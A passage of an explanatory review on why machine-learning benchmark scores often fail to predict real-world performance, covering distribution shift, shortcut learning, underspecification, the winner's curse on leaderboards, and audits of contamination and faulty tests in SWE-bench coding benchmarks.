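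In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) split a real gap in a similar way. In the study they analysed, language models identified 95% of medical conditions from complete descriptions written by doctors, but people who consulted the models identified only 34%. The models' accuracy fell to 83% when patients wrote the descriptions, and to 64% when the models also had to gather information over several turns of conversation. Raman and colleagues attribute this 31-point drop to assumptions that a better benchmark could test. They attribute the remaining 30 points to what people did with the answers, and measuring that requires a study of real decisions. They warn that the size of each step's share depends on the order of the steps, although the total for the first two doesn't.

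The original benchmark contained no descriptions by patients and no conversations, so reweighting it could not have recovered even the first 31 points, and a better benchmark would have needed new data.

### Who justifies the assumptions?

A randomised trial can estimate an effect without researchers knowing what else influences the outcome. Deaton and Cartwright object that formally transporting the estimate to another setting requires a complete and correct account of the causal structure, which is the kind of knowledge randomisation was supposed to make unnecessary.

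Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, replies that applying a result to another population is easier than the problem randomisation solves. Researchers may have no idea why patients choose one treatment over another and still know a good deal about how two populations differ. They even control part of the difference, since they recruit the participants. Pearl also relies on the completeness proof to argue that if the analysis shows an assumption is necessary, a critic who finds it too strong can only replace it with other assumptions. His main complaint is that Deaton and Cartwright recommend combining many kinds of evidence but provide no language for doing so, which leaves no way to tell valid inferences from invalid ones.

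In their reply, Deaton and Cartwright recommend the method, with caveats. Besides knowing some differences between two populations, researchers must know that the other relevant mechanisms are the same, so they need evidence for each square they leave out of a diagram. The framework also excludes causes that act on each other simultaneously, as supply, demand and price do.

The worked example suggests that both sides are right about different things. If the diagram has no square pointing at accuracy, the forecast is 74%, which is 9 points too high. With that square added, the method correctly shows that the benchmark results aren't enough to determine accuracy in the field. The mathematics shows how much depends on the square, but deciding whether to draw it takes knowledge of the setting. A radiographer might know, for example, that the hospital's older scanner produces blurred images when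 patients move.

This kind of knowledge is hard to standardise. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, writes that judging external validity takes clinical rather than statistical expertise, and often a detailed understanding of how doctors normally manage the condition. Deaton and Cartwright suggest that a school considering an innovation that succeeded on average in a trial might learn more by visiting a similar school where it failed. They criticise a US government guide for telling schools to look for trials in "school settings similar to yours" without defining "similar". Their own criterion, that both places share a causal structure and have the same average support factors, is more precise but no easier for a head teacher to apply, and it would be harder still for a regulator that has to treat dozens of suppliers alike.

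Researchers already use formal transport where good records exist. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, a review of such studies, includes one that carried the results of two heart-failure trials over to patients in a Scottish registry. *Transporting the effect of the ASSIST school‐based smoking prevention intervention* carries the results of a school trial over to young people in England, using later surveys.

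A hospital could combine the two approaches by asking its staff which mechanisms might differ, drawing them in a diagram and testing the most doubtful assumption on a small sample. In the worked example, 100 hard, labeled inputs from the field would probably be enough for that test. If the classifier got 45 of them right, the 95% interval would run from about 35% to 55%, which excludes the 60% measured on the benchmark.

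### Nudges in journals and in government

Behavioural economics offers a large comparison between research and ordinary use. A nudge is a small change, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that alters what people do without forbidding anything or significantly changing their financial incentives. Many governments have set up "nudge units" to apply the idea. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials in academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest nudge units in the United States.

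In trials published in journals, nudges raised take-up (the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged) by an average of 8.7 percentage points, a 33.4% increase over the comparison groups' average. In the nudge units' trials, the average increase was 1.4 points, or 8.0%. An official who used the journal results to predict the nudge units' results would have overestimated the effect about sixfold.

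DellaVigna and Linos's statistical model attributes about 70% of this gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points, to selective publication combined with small samples. Small trials can reliably detect only large effects. The working-paper version of *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) reported that the median treatment group in the journals had 484 people, enough to detect an effect of 6.3 points with 80% probability. The nudge units' median was 10,006 people, enough to detect 0.8 points. If researchers and journals set aside results that are not statistically significant, the published ones exaggerate the typical effect. Among the journal papers, the strongest result fell just above the usual significance threshold over four times as often as just below it. The working paper concluded that publication bias could explain the whole gap, but the final version attributed a smaller share to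 it.

Most of the gap therefore arose because the published average overstated what nudges had achieved even in the academic settings, not because of a failure of external validity. Applying the transport formula to that average would have produced an inflated estimate for the new population. An AI buyer has the same problem if developers publish only the benchmarks on which their systems did well.

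Differences between the nudges explain most of the remainder. Academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the nudge units usually sent letters or emails and looked at longer-term outcomes, so both the treatments and the outcomes varied, in Shadish, Cook and Campbell's terms. The units did not repeat the journals' exact nudges, so the comparison can't show how much any particular nudge's effect shrank at scale. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) reports that effects are also smaller where people have little motivation to begin with or where researchers define the outcome broadly.

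DellaVigna and Linos also asked researchers and practitioners to predict the average effect in the nudge units' trials. The median forecast was 4 points, almost three times the true figure. Among people who ran nudges professionally, the median was 1.95 points. This is some evidence that local knowledge helps, though the practitioners may have done better only because they had seen unpublished results.

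## Artificial perturbations and natural changes in data

Reweighting a benchmark doesn't help with kinds of input that it lacks, which robustness benchmarks try to supply. Synthetic shifts are made by altering existing test items, for instance by adding noise to photographs. Natural shifts come from collecting unaltered items in another place, at another time or by another method. Synthetic shifts are cheaper to produce and dominated early research, so it matters whether models that withstand them also withstand natural ones.

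*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The table shows how testers create each kind of shift used in the study.

| Shift | How testers make it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption (synthetic) | Apply an image effect to each photograph | Noise, blur, simulated fog, heavy compression |
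| Style change (synthetic) | Redraw each photograph in another visual style | A stylised copy of the ImageNet test set |
| Adversarial change (synthetic) | Search for the pixel changes that most damage the model's answer, within a fixed limit | No pixel value may move by more than 2/255 of its range |
| New dataset (natural) | Collect new photographs of the same categories | ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's own procedure |
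| Video frames (natural) | Take neighbouring frames that look alike to people, and count the model's worst answer | The worst frame in a group of about 20 |
| Filtered dataset (natural) | Collect photographs and keep those that an existing model gets wrong | ImageNet-A |

An adversarial search usually repeats three steps. The tester uses the model's internals to calculate how to change each pixel to increase the error, makes a small change, and brings any pixel that has changed by more than a set limit back within it. The limit keeps the total change small enough that a person would still give the same answer.

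Unlike synthetic shifts, natural shifts change many things at once, and nobody can list them all. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, uses the term "context shift" for meaningful changes in the process that generates the data. For example, if a hospital starts scanning patients earlier in their illness, its tumour classifier will have to detect smaller tumours, and adding blur to old scans doesn't reproduce that change.

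A weakness of filtered datasets is that they are hardest for the model used to filter them. Once models outperformed the one used to build ImageNet-A, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

### A second ImageNet

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid online workers the same labelling instructions, and kept 10,000 images. Even so, accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test set. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%, a loss equal to about five years of progress on ImageNet.

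Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts:

fall in accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap comes from developers tuning their models on the same test images for years, which may have inflated the scores. The distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the old and new photographs. Sampling error comes from chance, and with 10,000 images it is only about one percentage point either way.

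If tuning were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers had the longest history of tuning to build on. In fact they lost slightly less. AlexNet, an early model, fell by 12.5 points and the best model by 10.7. The ranking hardly changed, and a straight line described the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the models were almost exactly as accurate as on the original set. Other researchers have since argued that a statistical bias in selecting the images exaggerated the fall in accuracy. People seem to find the new photographs about as easy as the originals.

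### Separating robustness from accuracy

The straight line makes it harder to say which models are robust. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. B is still more accurate on the shifted data, but it has lost 14 points, while A has lost only 5.

Simply ranking models by their accuracy on shifted data would favour B, partly because B was more accurate to begin with. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict:

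ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

- acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the standard test.
- acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test.
- β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with standard accuracy x. Researchers estimate it by fitting a line through models that had no special robustness training.
- ρ(f) is the effective robustness, which is zero for a model on the line.

The line from ImageNetV2 would predict 68.6% for model A and 79.7% for model B. Model A scored 75%, so its effective robustness would be +6.4 points. Model B scored 76%, so its effective robustness would be −3.7 points.

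High effective robustness does not guarantee a better model, because a training method can raise it while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues add a measure of relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that has had the special training with the same model f without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

If a developer had retrained model B into model A, effective robustness would have risen by about 10 points, but relative robustness would have been −1 point, so people using the model on shifted data would have gotten slightly worse results. A useful method has to score above zero on both measures.

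### From synthetic to natural robustness

Of the 204 models, 86 had been trained or modified to make them robust. Many of these had high effective robustness to corruptions or adversarial changes, but little of it carried over to new photographs. Among the models with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05.

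Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and blur, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions. But models trained on brighter or blurred images were not substantially more robust on new datasets.

The video tests show why relative robustness matters. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist adversarial changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for those with a common design, ResNet-50, relative robustness on the same frames averaged −8.5 points, meaning they were less accurate on average than the ordinary version.

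Training on larger and more diverse data was the main thing that helped across several natural shifts, but the gains were small. The largest gain on ImageNetV2 came from a model trained on an extra 300 million images, which cut the fall in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on the same 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness. Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, and on fewer categories. Accuracy changed but effective robustness didn't, so the quantity of data alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. They suggest that the diversity of the data or the quality of its labels may matter, but their experiments don't show whether either does.

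Training on artificially perturbed images did help on one natural shift, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. A method that distorts training images in many ways achieved an effective robustness of 11.2 points on this set, and one adversarially trained model improved on both measures. This may be because paintings, like distorted images, differ from ordinary photographs in texture. A particular synthetic test may therefore be informative about a natural shift that resembles it, even though an average over dozens of corruptions is not.

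These results cover image classifiers from 2020. They are good evidence that a model's synthetic and natural robustness can differ, but the correlations may not hold for later kinds of model.

### Where ordinary accuracy is enough

Accuracy under natural shifts could still be predicted, however. Ordinary accuracy, which involves no robustness test, predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They stretched the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, where differences are compressed, and then fitted a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

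| Familiar data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | A repeat of the same collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pre-trained models | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

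On the small photographs, training for longer, changing the settings or adding more data of the same kind changed a model's accuracy on both familiar and new data but kept it on the same line. A developer who made the model more accurate on familiar data could therefore expect it to improve on the new data too.

Cancer detection was an important exception. Miller and colleagues trained models to recognise tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals, then tested them on slides from another hospital that stained and scanned its tissue differently. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on slides from the new one. The spread remained when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each model. This is a case of underspecification, in which models with equal test scores behave differently on other data. Some synthetic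 shifts, such as random noise, were also exceptions.

A hospital can't tell from a benchmark whether its scans are more like the satellite images or the tissue slides. It could find out by testing several classifiers on a labelled sample of its scans and checking whether they rank in the same order as on the benchmark.

### Benchmarks that leave shortcuts intact

The straight line is puzzling if models rely on spurious correlations, such as recognizing a cow by the grass behind it. If models were improving by exploiting these shortcuts, better models should sometimes do worse than weaker ones on new data.

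Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular test datasets never disturb the shortcuts that models rely on. They derive the conditions under which a shift will expose this reliance, and show that the linear correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed the correlation, which suggests that these datasets are poor tests of robustness to changes in the shortcuts.

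Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to look for the tube. A hypothetical example shows how a test on naturally shifted data can miss this fault. Suppose one model examines only the lungs and finds 80% of collapsed lungs, whether or not the patient has a tube. A second model also uses the tube, and finds 95% of the cases with a tube but 40% of those without.

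| Where the X-rays come from | Cases with a tube | Lungs-only model finds | Tube-reading model finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital's archive | 90% | 80% | 89.5% |
| Second hospital's archive | 85% | 80% | 86.8% |
| Patients not yet diagnosed | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The tube-reading model scores higher at both hospitals, so a benchmark built from their archives would rank it first and show only a small drop between them. But it is worse at diagnosing new patients, which is what a hospital would buy it for.

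Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for datasets in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, has broken the usual patterns. According to Stanford HAI, they also advise researchers to prefer benchmarks without the straight line, avoid averaging results across datasets, and select models with tests that reflect the intended use.

Their argument is consistent with the correlations that Miller and colleagues measured, but it limits what those correlations are evidence for. If a hospital's future patients will resemble those in the archive, including in how many have tubes, the benchmark ranking is still a good guide. Keeping only the datasets where the correlation fails would also make reversed rankings look more common than they are. Neither group sampled actual deployments to measure how often shortcuts stop working in them.

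Model rankings can also reverse on part of a new dataset even when accuracy on the whole dataset rises linearly with accuracy on familiar data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several tasks. They then used an algorithm to search the new data for a subset on which the models that were better on familiar data did worse. To check that a subset didn't just reflect peculiarities of the models used to find it, they tested it on other models.

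Across models, accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of +0.86 with accuracy on chest X-rays from a new hospital system. In a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays, the correlation was −0.60. Models that were better overall tended to do worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest, or with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. Subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of a set of online comments and 40% of the tissue slides from one hospital, but only 6% of a set of sketches. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was close to zero in subsets of the hardest images, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversals.

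MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A negative correlation shows less than that, only that models that were better on average tended to do worse on the new data. The algorithm also searched for images that would reverse the ranking, and an ordinary hospital's patients are not selected that way. A specialist clinic's patients might be, in effect, so a clinic for diseases of the lining of the lungs would have good reason to distrust a ranking based on all patients.

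### Five measurements and what improves them

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford study of more than 500 image models, scores each model from 0 to 1 on five qualities and averages the scores. Only one of the five, robustness, measures accuracy on new data. The robustness score is accuracy on shifted data divided by ordinary accuracy, so models A and B above would score 0.94 and 0.84. Because this score averages results from two natural shifts and one mild set of synthetic corruptions, it could hide that a model handles blurred images well but images from a new hospital badly.

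To see whether the qualities are correlated, the researchers removed the average differences between families of training methods, then compared the scores in pairs. For most pairs, one score accounted for less than 20% of the variation in the other. Calibration and robustness to shifts were an exception, and rose together on all three tasks.

| Change to training | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
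| Training on adversarial changes | Better resistance to such changes; lower ordinary accuracy and robustness to shifts on the wildlife task |
| Rescaling the model's confidence after training | Better calibration only |
| Methods that use information about subgroups | No consistent gain in robustness to shifts, which was their purpose |
| Adding ordinary distorted copies of training images | Combined score up by about 0.08, with gains in everything except ordinary accuracy |
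| Combining several models | Combined score up by 0.12, with gains in everything except flagging unfamiliar data |
| Fine-tuning a large pre-trained model | Combined score up by about 0.08, with large gains in robustness to shifts |

These results are more encouraging than CSET's summary, which says that methods generally improved one area at a time, with pre-training the main exception. Combining models raised the average score more than pre-training did. CSET also reports that adding distorted copies of training images did not clearly improve calibration, whereas Corso and colleagues found that its largest gains were in calibration. Their paper is the better source because it contains the measurements.

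The gains for distorted images and pre-training compare the best model in each group with the best ordinary model. A hospital that buys an average pre-trained classifier should expect a smaller gain. The combined score also gives all five qualities equal weight, but a hospital might care a lot about calibration and very little about adversarial attacks.

### Vision-language and language models

Most of these studies tested classifiers trained for a single task. Vision-language models learn from images and text together, and can attempt many tasks without further training. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested such models on the subsets where the rankings of ordinary classifiers had reversed, and found that the rankings of vision-language models did not reverse. The correlations ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 (0.94 for chest X-rays).

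The researchers warn against reading this as proof of robustness. These models had not been trained specifically on either the familiar or the new data, so the comparison did not measure the same thing for them as for models that had been. Alternatively, the models might have seen both during training, since many of the datasets are public.

Other work has found that vision-language models do use shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two of these models on examples in which a shortcut leads to the wrong answer. As the number of different shortcuts in the training data rose, the models did better on kinds of shortcut they had not seen before but worse on ordinary examples. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common each type of input is in deployment.

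Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that a language model's robustness largely follows from being good at the task. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from judging whether film reviews were positive to graduate-level science. Each model answered every question under 24 settings, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise and two levels of randomness in the model's output. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

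Average performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness. Some link is inevitable, because a model that is nearly always right can rarely be inconsistent, but this can't explain the whole link. If errors were independent, a model with 80% accuracy would be right in all 24 settings less than 1% of the time. On the film reviews, where accuracy was 95–97%, independent errors would give consistent answers on 33–54% of questions, but the models gave consistent answers on 81–94%.

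The 92.4% figure pools easy and hard datasets, so much of it reflects the difference in difficulty between tasks such as film reviews and graduate science. Within a single dataset, models with similar accuracy could still differ widely in consistency. On a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models from the same family, had accuracies within a point of each other, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. Effective robustness was designed to detect this kind of difference, which a buyer comparing the two models by accuracy would miss.

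Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that very high performance on a task may indicate that a model is ready for reliable deployment. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because all 24 settings are synthetic shifts applied to the same questions. It did not include newly collected questions, closed models or tasks other than classification. Even on the film reviews, between 6% and 19% of answers changed in at least one setting. If a company sorts 10,000 reviews a day, the labels of 600 to 1,900 of them could depend on details such as the wording of the instructions.

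## Choosing models by their benchmark scores

Developers use benchmark scores to decide which version of a model to release, and buyers use them to choose a product. Choosing by score introduces further errors, because models with equal scores may behave differently on other data, and the highest score probably reflects some luck as well as ability.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A training procedure searches for a model with low risk, which is its average error on data like the training data. Usually many models come close to the lowest risk that the procedure can reach. They form a set:

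near-equal set = all models f with R(f) ≤ R_min + ε

Some models perform about as well as the best one available. They satisfy R(f) ≤ R_min + ε, where R(f) is the risk of model f, R_min is the lowest risk available, and ε is a difference too small to matter on the test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a procedure underspecified if it could return many different models from this set. The models may rely on different cues, and an ordinary test can't separate them, so arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets.

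Underspecification differs from structural failure, in which the training data contain a false cue that a model has to use to get the best possible test score. Chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs are such a cue, because a tube reflects the doctor's diagnosis, which may draw on information that isn't in the image. Every well-trained model would therefore have the same fault. If the procedure is merely underspecified, some models with top scores use the false cue and others don't.

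Retraining a model can show whether a failure is structural or due to underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance details such as the model's starting values. They then compared the copies on an ordinary test and on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. If all the copies do worse on the stress tests by the same amount, the failure is probably structural. If some do much worse than others, the procedure is underspecified.

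In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The models' ordinary scores did not detectably help predict which of them would be most accurate on the pixelated images.

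The spread was much smaller on ObjectNet, a set of unaltered photographs of objects in unusual positions and places. The standard deviation was 0.2 points, about twice the figure for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. However, two copies typically gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25% of the ordinary ones. A company that replaced one copy with another would see little change in average accuracy but a large change in which photographs the system got wrong.

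The same team studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. They trained 15 versions, five seeds for each of three designs, on the records of about 700,000 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. On a 100-point measure of how well the alerts picked out real cases, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6.

Hospitals usually take routine blood samples in the morning, and take more at other times from patients who need closer monitoring. The time of a sample therefore gives some information about the patient, but that information depends on the hospital's routine, which may differ at another hospital. To test how much the models relied on this routine, the team changed the recorded times and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis.

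Scores fell only slightly, to between 33.5 and 35.2, but many individual alerts changed. When the team moved early-morning records to the night, one model dropped 1,700 of its alerts, and another, identical except for its random seed, dropped 1,663. Only 646 of the dropped alerts were common to both, so a hospital's choice between two apparently interchangeable models would have affected which patients it was warned about. The counts don't show how many of the lost alerts were correct, and they come from edited records, not from a hospital with a different routine.

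D'Amour and colleagues ran a more natural test in medical imaging. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tried them on a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on this camera than on the ordinary test. Two of the copies had about equally well-calibrated confidence on the four familiar cameras, but their calibration differed markedly on the new one.

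Developers can choose among models with nearly equal benchmark scores by using another criterion, such as a stress test that matches the intended use. This need not reduce ordinary accuracy. A kidney model trained without the recorded times scored 36.8, slightly above the other 15. However, the team could still recover the time of day from this model with 85% accuracy, because other entries in the records revealed it. Averaging many copies is not a dependable substitute for choosing one, because on the pixelated images the average of all 50 classifiers did worse than the best single classifier.

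### The winner's score

Now suppose that 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a tester tries each on 500 items. Chance in which items each model gets right produces a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

Some models will score above 80% and some below, and the leaderboard puts the luckiest at the top. If the errors are independent, its average score is

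expected best score ≈ true accuracy + c × standard error

The value of c depends on the number of models and is about 1.87 for 20. The winner will therefore score about 83.3% on average, even though it is no better than the others and would average 80% on new items. With 100 equal models, the winner's average score would be 84.5%. Four times as many items would halve the excess over 80%. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

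The errors are not independent in practice, because all the models answer the same items. A test with many easy items raises all 20 scores together, so only luck that the models don't share can help one of them win. If r is the correlation between two models' right and wrong answers, the winner's excess is multiplied by √(1 − r).

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller et al., 2019) measured this similarity among 66 ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the winner's expected score in the example from 83.3% to 82.1%. Mania and colleagues suggest this similarity is one reason why years of reuse did so little damage to ImageNet. Language models seem to share errors too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits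 the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64–0.67 between models' errors in estimating quantities, after the influence of extreme items was reduced.

Error that all 20 models share doesn't change their ranking, but it does shift their scores. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the shared error has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. An unusually easy set of items could make every score on the leaderboard two points too high, and comparing the models with one another would not reveal it.

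Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's excess on 14 real benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, whose leaderboard had 173 entries in February 2026. Each entry was a model together with the software that lets it read and edit code. The researchers ranked all the entries on smaller random samples of the tasks and measured how far the winner's score on each sample exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They then scaled the average excess to the size of the full benchmark. Because every entry faced the same tasks in each sample, the method accounts for luck that the entries shared.

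Two entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated excess was 0.9 points. That is much less than in the invented example, partly because most of the 173 entries were too weak to win by luck. The excess still matters for claims of progress, because seven of the top score's 13 rises during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues could not clearly separate the top 13 entries.

Across the 14 benchmarks, the excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest excess came from a benchmark with only 50 tasks. To check the correction, the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The top-ranked model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after.

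An error of this size is small compared with the 11 to 14 points that models lost on ImageNetV2. It matters mainly when a buyer is choosing between close competitors or when the benchmark is short. The correction covers only leaderboard entries. If a developer privately tests 30 versions of a model and submits the best, the published score is already inflated by an amount outsiders can't estimate.

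### Leaked answers and faulty tests

The calculations above assume that the items are new to the models and that the answers are marked correctly. Neither assumption holds for SWE-bench Verified. Each task comes from a real problem that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and the rest of the program still works.

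OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified because many tasks in an earlier version were unfair. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, August 2024) presented the new benchmark as a more reliable measure of a model's ability to solve real software problems. Developers soon made its scores a standard part of their product announcements.

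On 23 February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and advised others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the description didn't mention. One test required a function called "get_annotation", so a working fix that used another name failed.
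- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One description covered a single problem, but the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The audited tasks were unusually hard, so the 59.4% fault rate applies only to them. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solved every task except these would score 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached.

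OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 prompt three other models over 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview all reproduced parts of the original fixes or descriptions. Gemini reproduced the exact code change, including the line numbers, when given only a task's ID.

Contamination can help a model pass faulty tests, because a model that remembers the original fix may know a requirement that the task description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks (6.2% of the benchmark) that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned an unstated parameter and the software release that had introduced it. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but OpenAI did not report the size of either effect, so nobody can correct an old score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

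OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the tests were so lax that incomplete fixes could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the rest can contribute at most 70 points to a score, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks.

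OpenAI competes on these leaderboards, and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that the company may gain from retiring one where contamination inflates its rivals' scores. The faults are still real, since OpenAI published examples that anyone can check and reported contamination in its own model. But Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI did not release its verdict on each task, so other developers can't rescore their models on the sound ones. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with a record of its audits, of the unstated requirements in its tests and of the checks for leaks, along with a separate score on any cleaner subset.

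### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks but still sees a scientific case for them. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he notes that researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians had advised locking them away. Image recognition made real progress for a decade while researchers competed on these public test sets, which by the textbook should have produced worthless results. Hardt explains this by arguing that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models, and the rankings held up on ImageNetV2 and ImageNot.

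This is a good reply to the claim that heavy reuse makes benchmarks useless. Many faults cancel out in a ranking. If all models fail the same 82 broken programming tasks, each loses the same number of points and their order doesn't change.

However, the result in *ImageNot* is evidence about model designs, because Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) trained each design from scratch on the new data. A hospital usually buys a finished model that someone else trained on other data. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 all had the same design, and their ordinary scores did not predict how they ranked on pixelated images.

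Hardt also says that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to language models. Developers train these on huge collections of web text, so some models have trained more than others on the kind of task in a given benchmark, and a weaker model may score higher as a result. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that had memorized the answers to ten tasks it would otherwise have failed would gain two points, more than the gap between first and fourth place. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific examples before testing. This compares underlying ability more fairly, but a customer who will use the model as sold may care more about its performance without the extra training.

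When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking by averaging ranks, adding other models can also change which of two models comes out ahead. Suppose model A comes first on two tasks and second on a third, while model B comes second on the first two and first on the third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Then the tester adds two weaker models, which finish behind both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2.00 and B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks would avoid this reversal, but the result would then depend on how the tester scaled each task's scores.

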